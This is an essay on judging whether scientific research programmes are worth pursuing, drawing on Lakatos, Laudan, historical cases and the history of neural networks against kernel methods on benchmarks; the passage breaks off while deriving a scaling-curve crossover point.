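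Lakatos took examples of both from the history of Bohr's atom. In one, each repair to the model led to something that an experimenter could check. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced a series of spectral lines that physicists attributed to hydrogen, although on Bohr's model hydrogen could not emit them. Bohr answered in 1913 that the lines came from helium that had lost an electron, and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube containing helium and chlorine but no hydrogen. Fowler then objected that Bohr's wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, and when he let the electron and nucleus circle their common centre of gravity, the calculated wavelengths matched the measured ones.

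A later repair was different. Bohr's formula for the light from two-atom molecules contained the term $m^2$, which didn't match the measurements, so his followers replaced it with $m(m+1)$, which did. Lakatos calls this "sadly ad hoc", since nothing in the theory required the change. (Quantum mechanics later gave $m(m+1)$ as the correct term. A repair can be arbitrary and still be right.)

Lakatos thought it a "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold the first version of a programme to strict tests. A programme may need decades of theoretical work before it predicts anything new. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, trailed for decades behind a rival that described heat without reference to atoms. It overtook the rival only in 1905, with the theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. So Lakatos advised against dropping a young programme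 merely because it hasn't caught up with a powerful rival. He thought scientists should shelter it "for a while", as long as it would count as progressive if the rival didn't exist.

Lakatos did not say how long scientists should wait before giving up on a degenerating programme. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, published in the same volume as Lakatos's paper, Feyerabend argued that this omission ruins the rule. What looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a long advance, so without a time limit the rule never requires anyone to stop. With a time limit, it faces Lakatos's own objection to instant rejection. If scientists may wait ten years, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?"

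Lakatos, in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He thought it "perfectly rational to play a risky game", so a scientist could stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as she didn't deny its poor record and was honest about the risk. But he also said that research foundations should refuse to fund such scientists and journals should refuse to publish their papers.

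The reply works for a salaried theorist who needs little equipment. It works less well where research is expensive, because refusing money there stops the work, and the foundation has to decide when to do so. Lakatos conceded that such decisions take common sense and may be controversial. Still, Feyerabend's dilemma is less serious than it looks, because a time limit can be both arbitrary and useful. A bank may lend to a new restaurant for only three years because it has other uses for the money, even though it has no proof that a fourth year would be wasted. The limit comes from the budget, so its expiry should not be treated as evidence that the idea was bad.

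### Laudan's rule, with numbers

In *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan proposed something easier to measure, the rate of progress of a research tradition, his term for a family of related theories. He scored a tradition by the number and importance of the problems its theories solve, minus the number and importance of those that count against them. Its rate of progress is the change in that score over time. *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser 1991) quotes his rule that it is always rational to pursue a tradition whose rate of progress is higher than its rivals'. A newcomer can therefore be worth pursuing even when the incumbent's score is far higher.

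Suppose the incumbent has 1,000 researchers and the newcomer 20, and count every solved problem equally.

| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 20 |
| Problems solved per year | 40 | 3 |
| Problems per researcher per year | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Researcher-years per problem | 25 | 6.7 |

The incumbent has the higher yearly total, 40 to 3, but the newcomer's total per researcher is nearly four times as high. Laudan's definition doesn't divide by the number of researchers, so on a literal reading the incumbent has the higher rate. That reading penalizes an idea for being unpopular. Duerr and Fischer make this objection with Einstein's general relativity, which stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived spectacularly. If a high rate were necessary for pursuit, physicists ought to have abandoned it around 1940. But Laudan's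 rule gives a sufficient reason to pursue the faster tradition and doesn't forbid anyone to work on the slower one. Anyone who uses it to close down a slow newcomer is treating a high rate as necessary, which the rule doesn't claim.

Counting solved problems per researcher adjusts for a paradigm's unpopularity, but luck affects the result more when the group is small. Suppose the newcomer's 20 researchers were only as productive as the incumbent's, at 0.04 problems each per year. They would solve an average of 0.8 problems a year. If solutions arrive independently, they would still solve 3 or more by chance in about one year out of twenty, and a field with a hundred such newcomers would see about five such results every year. The probability that a given newcomer would solve at least 15 problems in five years by chance is much lower, about 1 in 50,000.

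A more serious objection is that a young programme takes the easiest problems first. Suppose the newcomer's rate per head halves every five years as these run out:

$$r(t) = 0.15 \times 2^{-t/5}.$$

After five years the rate is 0.075, and after ten it is 0.0375, slightly below the incumbent's 0.04, so the lead lasts about nine and a half years. If the rate halves every two years instead, the lead lasts less than four. On either assumption the twenty researchers were right to begin, since somebody should solve the easy problems. But they would be wrong to expect a rate of 0.15 for the rest of their careers, and a foundation would be wrong to move 500 people to the rival paradigm because of that early rate.

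The easy problems may also be ones that the incumbent solved long ago. If the incumbent had already solved two of the newcomer's three, the newcomer adds one new solution a year, or 0.05 per researcher, which is too close to the incumbent's 0.04 for the difference to mean anything. It would also help to know the incumbent's early record. If its first 20 researchers solved 5 problems a year, or 0.25 each, the newcomer's 0.15 looks less impressive.

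A new programme's early rate of solving problems can also be too low as a forecast, because the programme may have to build its instruments and mathematics before it can solve anything. This seems to have been true of the kinetic theory. An outsider often can't tell whether the rate in the first few years is too high or too low.

All these figures depend on people being able to count problems. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, conceded to his critics that his theory still needed clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighting them. Moser adds that, under Laudan's definitions, an arbitrary patch counts as progress if it raises the score. A programme could then improve its rate of progress by adding such patches faster.

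### Other signs of promise

Later philosophers have looked for signs of promise that don't depend on how many problems an idea has solved, and Duerr and Fischer list several of their proposals. Laurie Anne Whitt (1992) suggested empirical fertility and conceptual viability. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer (2014) asked whether a theory has the potential to become coherent, both internally and with the rest of science. Chris Haufe's *Fruitfulness* (2024) focuses on an idea's capacity to lead to further research.

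Duerr and Fischer combine such signs in a comparison of costs and benefits, which they take from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce observed that hypotheses are plentiful, while testing each one takes time, energy and money. The benefits are the virtues that a theory could reasonably come to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect phenomena that had seemed unrelated. The costs are the time and resources needed to investigate it, and simple, familiar ideas tend to need less. A project can also be useful when its main idea fails, for example by producing a new technique. The best case is a project that is worthwhile almost whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not they found the particle they were looking for, the Higgs boson.

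Some of these signs are easier to check beforehand than others. A laboratory can estimate the cost of a trial to within a factor of two or three, and it can ask whether anyone has described a feasible test and what result would count against the idea. Fischer (2026), in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, notes that philosophers often treat testability as a key criterion, and he assesses experiments by their precision, their simplicity and how clear a signal they would give. Logical consistency can also be partly checked beforehand. Fertility mostly becomes apparent after people have done the work, which limits its use in deciding whether to do it. Potential explanatory power is a matter of judgment, and Duerr and Fischer accept that competent judges will weigh the virtues differently and may rationally disagree.

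In a live dispute, the signs may not favor any one side. In *Promising Stabs in the Dark*, Wolf and Duerr (2024) apply the same method to dark energy, which is whatever makes the expansion of the universe appear to speed up. They conclude that no existing approach to dark energy is clearly more promising than its rivals, which is a separate question from which approach is more likely to be true.

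In *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), Jamie Shaw raises a worry, inspired by Feyerabend, about whether we can judge which ideas are worth pursuing at all. Defenders of an idea can answer any objection to pursuing it by saying that further work might remove the objection. This seems logically right, but it has less force when researchers must choose between ideas, because defenders of every other neglected idea can say the same, and researchers can't fund them all.

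### Three histories

Signs of promise are easy to find in a theory that everyone now knows to be correct. A fair test has to include at least one theory that failed, and it has to use what people knew when they were deciding.

**Copernican astronomy.** Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's and had no physics for a moving Earth, but it could explain why planets sometimes seem to stop and go backwards. This happens when the Earth overtakes an outer planet or an inner planet overtakes the Earth. Ptolemy needed a separate circle for each planet and had to match its timing to the Sun, but couldn't explain why they matched. Copernicus's arrangement also fixed the relative sizes of the planets' orbits, which Ptolemy's astronomy left open. Duerr and Fischer repeat Kuhn's observation that Copernicus's system explained the general pattern of the motions more simply than Ptolemy's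 but was about as complicated for calculating positions.

Besides the missing physics, Copernicus's theory faced a serious objection. If the Earth travels round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody could see this shift. Copernicus replied that the stars were too far away. He was right, but nobody published a convincing measurement of the shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. The historian Robert Westman could identify only ten people who adopted the theory's main claims between 1543 and 1600. By Lakatos's test, the programme was doing poorly in 1600 because it had hardly any confirmed new predictions.

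In 1610 Galileo's telescope showed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Lakatos credits the Copernicans with predicting the phases and says that Tycho Brahe's followers explained them only afterwards. That seems unfair to Tycho. In his system of 1588 the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and the phases follow from this as directly as they do from Copernicus's system. The phases refuted Ptolemy's system but didn't decide between Tycho's and Copernicus's. Kuhn gives more credit to Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627, whose superior accuracy was a major factor in converting astronomers to Copernicanism.

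**Continental drift.** The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and moved apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together, matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice sheets in countries that are now hot. His opponents explained the fossils by land bridges that had sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that continental rock is too light to sink into the denser rock of the sea floor, and this objection was a real difficulty for the incumbent theory.

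Wegener could not adequately explain what moved the continents. He suggested tidal forces and a weak force pushing land towards the equator, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed in the 1920s that these were far too small. Wegener also cited repeated readings of Greenland's longitude, which seemed to show it moving west by many metres a year. The real figure is a couple of centimetres, so his most precise evidence was wrong. If geologists had judged theories by measured drift, they would have favoured Wegener's correct theory because of a faulty measurement.

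Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism in the late 1920s, in which radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and these carry the continents along. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, remained unconvinced, partly because nobody could observe the currents. Strong evidence came from studies of magnetism in old rocks during the 1950s and from magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained in 1963. By about 1970 most geologists had accepted that continents move.

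Šešelja and Erik Weber (2012) argue that continental drift was already worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century, and that it was irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of further work. Their argument is persuasive about the theory's explanations. But they were applying a standard developed in the twenty-first century to a theory they knew had succeeded, and it is hard to be sure that the same standard would have ruled out theories that failed.

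**The vortex atom.** In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings of swirling motion in the ether, which he treated as a fluid. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid never dies out, which would explain why atoms last. Rings knotted in different ways might be the different elements, and their vibrations might produce each element's characteristic colours of light. The theory assumed only the ether and the laws of motion. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theoretical physicist in Britain, praised it for assuming so little.

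The historian Helge Kragh counts about 25 scientists who wrote some 60 papers on the vortex atom. Peter Guthrie Tait drew up tables of knots, hoping that they would correspond to the elements. J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, won a Cambridge prize for work on how vortex rings could combine, and tried to derive chemical bonding from it. The mathematics was very hard, and nobody managed to calculate the spectrum of a single element or give a satisfactory explanation of gravity. Kelvin tried for years to prove that a vortex ring would keep its shape, but failed and concluded that it wouldn't.

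The signs of promise come out as follows if one judges each theory roughly when scientists had to decide about it.

| | Copernicus, 1560 | Drift, 1930 | Vortex atom, 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea explains facts that the rival treats separately | Yes | Yes | In prospect |
| Fits the accepted physics | No | No | Yes |
| Support from leading scientists | Little | Some | Strong |
| Surprising prediction confirmed | No | No | No |
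| Decisive test within reach | No | No | No |
| Strong evidence first arrives | 1610 | 1950s | Never |

The ratings are rough, but on almost every line the failed theory does at least as well as the two that succeeded. It was also the only one of the three that fitted the physics of its day. A committee that chose by these signs might well have funded Kelvin and turned down Wegener.

A deadline wouldn't have separated the vortex atom from continental drift and Copernican astronomy either. Copernicus's followers first saw the phases of Venus 67 years after he published his theory. With a deadline that long, physicists would have kept working on the vortex atom until 1934, more than twenty years after Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus. With a deadline of 25 years, physicists would have abandoned the vortex atom in 1892, but geologists would have abandoned drift in 1937, and astronomers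 would have abandoned Copernicus's theory in 1568, three years before Kepler was born.

Physicists lost little by pursuing the vortex atom. About 25 people worked on it part-time, and Tait's tables of knots helped start knot theory, which biologists now use to study tangled DNA. Few physicists would say that Kelvin should have given up in 1870. If he had persuaded a thousand people to join him, the same failure would have been a serious waste.

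Scientists also had different reasons for stopping. Jeffreys's calculation ruled out the forces that Wegener had proposed, but the continents could still have moved for some other reason, and Holmes soon suggested one. Kelvin's problem was with the ring itself, whose permanence had been the theory's main attraction. If the rings spread out and lost their shape, no adjustment elsewhere in the theory would turn them into atoms. This was a much better reason to stop than the number of spectra he had failed to calculate.

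## Neural networks against kernel methods, and what the benchmarks measured

Neural networks kept pace with kernel methods on one benchmark in the 1990s, scored badly on another in the 2000s and easily won a third in 2012, although their basic method changed very little in that time. Both sides published their scores on the same datasets, so anyone can check that the results don't fit the usual story, in which networks trailed everywhere until 2012 and then suddenly took over.

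### Reading digits

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, the US Postal Service supplied the training data because it wanted machines to read ZIP codes. The team, which included Yann LeCun, built a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every small patch of an image. A filter that learns to detect a vertical stroke in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere.

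LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, report that banks began using the system in cash machines in 1993 and in large cheque-reading machines in 1996. By the late 1990s it was reading more than 10 percent of all cheques in the United States.

On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, neural networks and SVMs alternately set the record for accuracy. These are some of the best results of the period, all from systems also trained on shifted or distorted copies of the training digits.

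| Year | System | Wrong answers on 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | SVM | 80 |
| 1998 | Three convolutional networks combined | 70 |
| 2002 | SVM | 56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | 40 |

The gaps are small. The last two systems differ by only sixteen errors, and a different test set of 10,000 digits could easily have changed either system's count by six or seven.

Neural networks went out of fashion even though they hadn't lost to SVMs on digit recognition. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews and publication counts, attributes this largely to the difficulty of training them. Training a network, unlike training an SVM, wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution, so a decent result took several attempts and a lot of adjustment, and training was slow on ordinary processors. Many researchers also thought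 that deep networks lacked theoretical elegance, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Some of these were good reasons to prefer an SVM, but error rates didn't measure any of them.

### Thirty pictures of each object

Neural networks did badly on photographs. Caltech-101 contains pictures of 101 kinds of object, and researchers commonly trained on 30 pictures of each, or about 3,000 in all. LeCun and his colleagues reported that a standard convolutional network with two stages of filters classified 32.0 percent of the test pictures correctly. A popular SVM system scored about twice that.

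They then added two fixed arithmetic steps after each set of filters. One was rectification, which here means taking the absolute value of each filter's response. A filter that detects edges gives a positive number where dark turns to light and a negative number where light turns to dark. The standard network averaged neighbouring responses, so +0.8 next to −0.8 averaged to 0, as if there were no edge. With absolute values, the average is 0.8.

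The other step was contrast normalization. It replaces each response $x$ with

$$y = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\max(c, \sigma)},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a weighted average of the responses nearby, $\sigma$ measures how widely they vary, and $c$ is the average of $\sigma$ over the image. A faint edge in a dim part of the picture then counts for about as much as a sharp one in bright light, and the floor $c$ stops the network from blowing up noise in blank areas.

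| Percent correct on Caltech-101 | Standard network | With rectification | With rectification and normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters, never trained | 8.8 | 33.7 | 62.9 |
| Random start, then backpropagation | 29.7 | 59.5 | 64.7 |
| Filters pre-trained without labels, then backpropagation | 32.0 | 60.5 | 65.5 |

The best network scored 65.5 percent, level with the popular SVM system. It had the same number of filters as the network that scored 32 percent, and it learned from the same pictures by the same procedure. Two lines of arithmetic had doubled the score, so the low score came from an unfinished design rather than from a limit of the approach or a need for more than 3,000 pictures. Convolutional networks had traditionally used a smooth squashing function, the hyperbolic tangent, which had caused no obvious trouble on digits.

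With both extra steps in place (the top row of the table), filters filled with random numbers and never trained scored 62.9 percent. Training the filters added less than three points. The main argument for neural networks was that they learn which features of an image matter. Learning made so little difference on Caltech-101 that the benchmark was a poor test of that argument.

Part of the SVM's score on Caltech-101 was due to features designed by hand. An SVM working directly on the pixels of a photograph does poorly, so the popular system first described each picture with SIFT, a set of features designed by the computer scientist David Lowe, and gave that description to the SVM. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, edited by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), says that kernel methods always depended on an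 extraordinary amount of such engineering in difficult domains. He recalls a saying among practitioners that one great feature was worth more than any difference between algorithms.

The repaired network had caught up with a well-known competing method, but it still trailed the best systems, which combined several kernels and several kinds of hand-designed features and scored above 70 percent.

### ImageNet in 2012

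ImageNet was much larger than PASCAL VOC, the established contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 20 classes in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 in 1,000 classes. Jia Deng and colleagues had presented ImageNet in 2009. Dotan and Milli repeat Deng's recollection that sceptics asked why anyone would try thousands of objects when programs couldn't recognize one properly. For its first two years, the ImageNet competition ran as a side event to PASCAL VOC.

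The two datasets had similar numbers of images per class, roughly 1,000 and 1,500. But a network learns its filters from all the classes together, and an edge detector that helps it recognize dogs also helps it recognize teapots. The total number of images therefore matters, and ImageNet's was about 74 times as large.

It was also too large for an ordinary kernel method. With 1.2 million training images, the table of similarities between every pair has 1.44 trillion entries. Contestants mostly applied simpler linear classifiers to hand-designed features. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists one entry from 2010 that used a linear SVM and had a top-5 error of 33.6 percent. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct class isn't among the five the program names.

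| Year | Entry | Top-5 error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Winner | 25.8 |
| 2012 | Runner-up | 26.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, competition images only | 16.4 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, with additional ImageNet images | 15.3 |

AlexNet was a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Writers quote both of its scores, 16.4 and 15.3 percent, often without explaining the difference. For the 16.4 percent, the team averaged five networks trained only on the images the organizers supplied. For the 15.3 percent, it added two networks first trained on the wider ImageNet collection. The like-for-like margin over the runner-up is 9.8 points, based on the 16.4 percent score. Writers who put it at about 11 points use the 15.3 percent score.

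The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. That may mean the older approach had nearly stopped improving, but the organizers had also introduced 90 dog breeds, which made the 2012 task harder.

AlexNet differed from LeCun's 1989 network in more than size, although Koch and Peterson describe the two as otherwise almost identical. Training on graphics chips allowed it to have eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, up from three layers and about 10,000. But its units also set negative responses to zero, much like the rectification that had rescued the network's performance on Caltech-101. In the team's test on a smaller dataset, a network with such units trained about six times as fast as one with the hyperbolic tangent. The team also used dropout, a newer technique that switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.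 Without ten years of small improvements, a larger network might well have failed.

Deep networks had won computer vision contests before AlexNet. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won four between May 2011 and September 2012, the last ten days before the ImageNet result. These wins made little impression outside the group's area. After the ImageNet result, researchers changed their minds within about two years. By 2014 nearly every entry in the ImageNet competition was a deep network, and in 2015 the winner's error was 3.57 percent.

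### Small tables

In 2014, when most entries in the ImageNet competition were deep networks, older methods still led in a comparison by Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (*Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*). They ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets. Most of the datasets were tables with a row for each patient, flower or loan application and a column for each measurement. They scored each classifier's accuracy on a dataset as a share of the best accuracy any classifier reached on it.

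A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, came first with an average of 94.1 percent of the maximum. An SVM with the Gaussian kernel came second with 92.3 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neural networks did respectably, with five in the top 20.

The tables were small. More than half had fewer than 1,000 rows, the smallest had 10, and the largest had 130,064. The researchers had left out 25 large-scale datasets because their programs weren't designed for data of that size. They were open about this practical decision, but it removed the problems on which a deep network would have had the best chance. Michael Wainberg and colleagues objected in 2016 that the researchers had also tuned some classifiers without a properly separate test set, and that the study's own statistics did not put random forests clearly ahead of SVMs or neural networks.

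The older methods kept their lead on tables for about another decade, during which boosted trees (decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before) replaced random forests as the usual choice. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based methods still beat deep learning on tables of around 10,000 rows. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of up to 10,000 rows. On average it did better in a few seconds than boosted trees tuned for four hours.

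TabPFN's developers trained it in advance on more than 100 million artificial tables, which a program had generated from random rules. When a user gives it a new table in which only some rows have answers, it fills in the missing ones in a single pass, without the usual training on that table. On TabArena, a continually updated benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues started in 2025, pretrained networks of this kind were strongest on smaller datasets, while boosted trees remained strong contenders overall. Networks now lead on the problems where they looked least suitable in 2014, having learned most of what they needed from other data. A comparison that trained every method from scratch on 300 rows could not have shown that this was possible.

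### How a benchmark favours one side

The size of the dataset evidently had a lot to do with which method won. Dotan and Milli make a broader argument about ImageNet, which people often cite as proof that deep learning is better than other model types. Citing it this way assumes that methods should be compared where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. After 2012 researchers changed their idea of a fair test at the same time as their preferred method. Dotan and Milli borrow a comparison from Lakatos: Newton's early optics dealt with the bending of light and Huygens's with interference, so anyone who treats an experiment on bending as decisive has already chosen which problem matters more. A researcher concerned about privacy or electricity use could reasonably ask for a score that accounts for the data and power a method consumes.

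The ImageNet result doesn't oblige anyone to judge methods by how well they do on large datasets, but it doesn't follow that the winners picked that standard. ImageNet's makers chose its size three years before AlexNet, and systems of the older kind won the competition twice. People also want large tests for reasons unrelated to neural networks. A company with a billion photographs to sort has no reason to train on only 3,000 of them. A hospital that has records of 300 patients with a rare disease should pay more attention to results on small tabular datasets. Each can judge which method suits it without knowing which is better in general.

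The choice of metric also affects how methods compare. Koch and Peterson describe how early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Later papers mostly gave a table of accuracies, which doesn't show whether a method needed a thousand examples or a million to reach its score. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that under the top-5 rule, a program gets full marks for one correct guess even if its other four are absurd. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures could reasonably carry more than one label, and when experts supplied several labels per picture, the gaps between models shrank.

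Many benchmarks now combine several tasks into one score, so the choice of tasks can decide the winner. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took more than 55 language models with scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They averaged the scores over each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks and found six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. On another benchmark, for models that handle long inputs, leaving out a single task changed the winner in two of the four cases they list.

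Dehghani and colleagues also think that a benchmark's tasks can favor one type of design. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two pieces of text. This helps Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because a Transformer relates every word in its input to every other word. They suggest that researchers might have put more work into convolutional networks for language if the tasks had been different but equally sensible. This guess is plausible, but nobody can check it.

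The rank reversals are less alarming than they may look, because most of the 55 models were Transformer variants with similar scores, and small changes easily reorder such models. When scores are further apart, the order tends to hold, as the ImageNet ranking did on other datasets. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that ranking also held when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images by ImageNet's original procedure, although the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse. A lead as large as AlexNet's therefore probably did not depend on which photographs the organizers chose, though it could have depended on how many, since the networks in these comparisons had learned from large datasets.

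A new method also starts late, when researchers are already sharing settings, code and partly trained networks that suit the incumbent. Dehghani and colleagues worry that a completely new approach can't compete with methods that people have tuned so carefully. Published papers can instead be biased toward the new method. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues discuss the complaint that people who propose a new classifier tune it carefully but run the older ones on their default settings. A competition such as ImageNet's reduces that problem, because every team enters its own best system, but it doesn't make up for a team's late start.

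Hardware can put a newcomer at a disadvantage before anyone computes a score. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Neural networks are her main example, because they depend heavily on graphics chips. An ordinary processor handles few operations at once and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

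People had seen the need for special hardware long before. In the early 1990s, Bell Labs built ANNA, a chip for convolutional networks that could do four billion multiplications and additions a second. Hooker thinks such chips failed because custom silicon was too expensive to keep improving without a mass market. Graphics chips had a mass market because people bought them to play video games. The timing of neural networks' success therefore had a good deal to do with the demand for video games.

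Hooker's account fits object recognition better than digit recognition, where networks did well on the hardware of the 1990s. It is also hard to apply to ideas that haven't succeeded. Capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017, are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run tolerably on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that researchers now use for everything else. Perhaps they would do well on other hardware, or perhaps they aren't a very good idea, and Hooker admits that such questions are difficult to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a program refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. This seems a weaker example, since most text-diffusion programs contain a Transformer and run on those same standard chips.

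Koch and Peterson think that all this has left AI research with what they call a monoculture, in which one approach dominates. They estimated how many papers appeared on each type of method from 1993 to 2018. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number of papers on other methods stayed about level. The other methods' share shrank because the field as a whole grew very fast. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* overstates this decline when it says that the other methods rapidly faded away.

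Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for part of this, because the need to beat the best published score rewards small changes to proven methods. They also blame money, because companies like predictable returns. In 2022 the US government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion. An Apple scientist told the historians that more data and computing power guarantee at least some improvement, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that deep networks are so opaque that reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything but their scores, which made benchmarks even more important.

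These explanations are plausible, but the publication counts can't confirm them. Researchers would have moved to deep learning in similar numbers if it had simply been the better method for most of what they wanted to do. To distinguish between these possibilities, we would need to know what SVMs or Bayesian methods would have achieved with ten years of the same attention, which nobody tested.

### A route for outsiders

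Benchmarks have also often helped unpopular methods. In the 1980s most academic work on speech recognition relied on rules about grammar and sound that experts wrote by hand. A rival approach, the hidden Markov model, used recordings to estimate which words tend to follow which and how each is likely to sound, then picked the most probable sentence. It did not draw on linguists' knowledge of language. John Makhoul, who worked on such models, told Koch and Peterson that linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering". In DARPA's first benchmarking contest, in 1987, a system of each kind transcribed the same recordings. The statistical system won narrowly, to general surprise. The next year, with five more teams taking part, it won decisively.

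The scoring was crude because it counted correct words regardless of whether a mistake ruined the meaning of the sentence. But it settled a question that experts had argued over for years without resolving, and the side with less prestige won.

Without benchmarks, an outsider had few ways to win such an argument. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers remember natural language processing before benchmarks as a small community, centred on a few American institutions, where everybody knew each other. People showed their progress with toy demonstrations, which audiences judged by how impressed they were. Someone from outside that community with an unfashionable method would have needed an invitation to demonstrate it.

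Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, makes this case for ImageNet in the collection by Goldblum and colleagues. He recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning and thinks it took a striking result on a test everyone understood to change people's minds. Without such benchmarks, he says, "it may have been many more years" before the field accepted deep learning, and he doesn't rule out that it would still be resisting. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems likewise calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking.

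Wilson is guessing about a history that didn't happen. If only ImageNet had been missing, the delay would probably have been short, because deep networks were already winning other vision contests and had just produced very good results in speech recognition. But those were also benchmark results, and in a field without any shared tests, Hinton and LeCun would have had to persuade people who found their method inelegant and impractical. In that case, many more years seems a fair estimate.

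Judging by this contest, benchmarks helped neural networks more than they held them back, but only once the networks were good enough to win. Before that, the networks depended on a few stubborn researchers and someone willing to fund them. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme under Hinton in 2004, when networks' scores on photographs would not have justified it. Networks also needed the right benchmark. On Caltech-101 they could match rival methods, but learning features added less than three points to their score. The full benefit of learning features showed only on a dataset hundreds of times larger, which Deng's group had to build while colleagues told them the work was pointless.

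Recent work on the validity of benchmarks gives some guidance on when a low score reveals a real limit. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 entries predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best entry scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that these scores show life outcomes to be unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and the surveys had measured the things that matter. Similar conditions would not have been met for the neural network that scored 32 percent on Caltech-101, because it was a single design, with a squashing function that people used mainly out of habit, and it was trained on 3,000 pictures.

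In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that researchers should rely less on benchmark scores. He thinks that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which puts simple new ideas from small groups at a disadvantage. He wants researchers who propose an idea to state what it should cause a model to do, and then to test for that effect with an experiment, which can be small. The Caltech-101 table comes close to this. It shows the effect of changing one step at a time, so readers can see why the standard network did badly, which they could not have learned from its best score alone. But an idea can work as predicted and still be of little use. In 2010, no one could have predicted from the table that a much larger network of the same kind would win ImageNet two years later.

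## Performance curves that cross, and the cost of eliminating early

A researcher can estimate how well a method will perform at a larger size by training several small versions and extending the trend. This became common with language models after 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the models' error falls along a smooth curve as training runs grow. A method that trails its rival in a small test may overtake it in a larger one if its error falls faster.

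### Where two curves cross

The error here is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Part of it is irreducible, because no model could predict every word that a stranger is about to write. The rest, the reducible loss, often falls roughly as a power of the computing used:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-a}.$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $A$ sets the height of the curve, and $a$ sets how fast it falls. Each tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the loss by $10^{-a}$, a cut of 11 percent if $a$ is 0.05 and 15 percent if it is 0.07.

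Give the incumbent the constants $A_1$ and $a_1$, and the newcomer $A_2$ and $a_2$. Their losses are equal when $A_1C^{-a_1} = A_2C^{-a_2}$, or $C^{a_2-a_1} = A_2/A_1$, so the crossover is at

$$C^* = \left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/(a_2-a_1)}.$$

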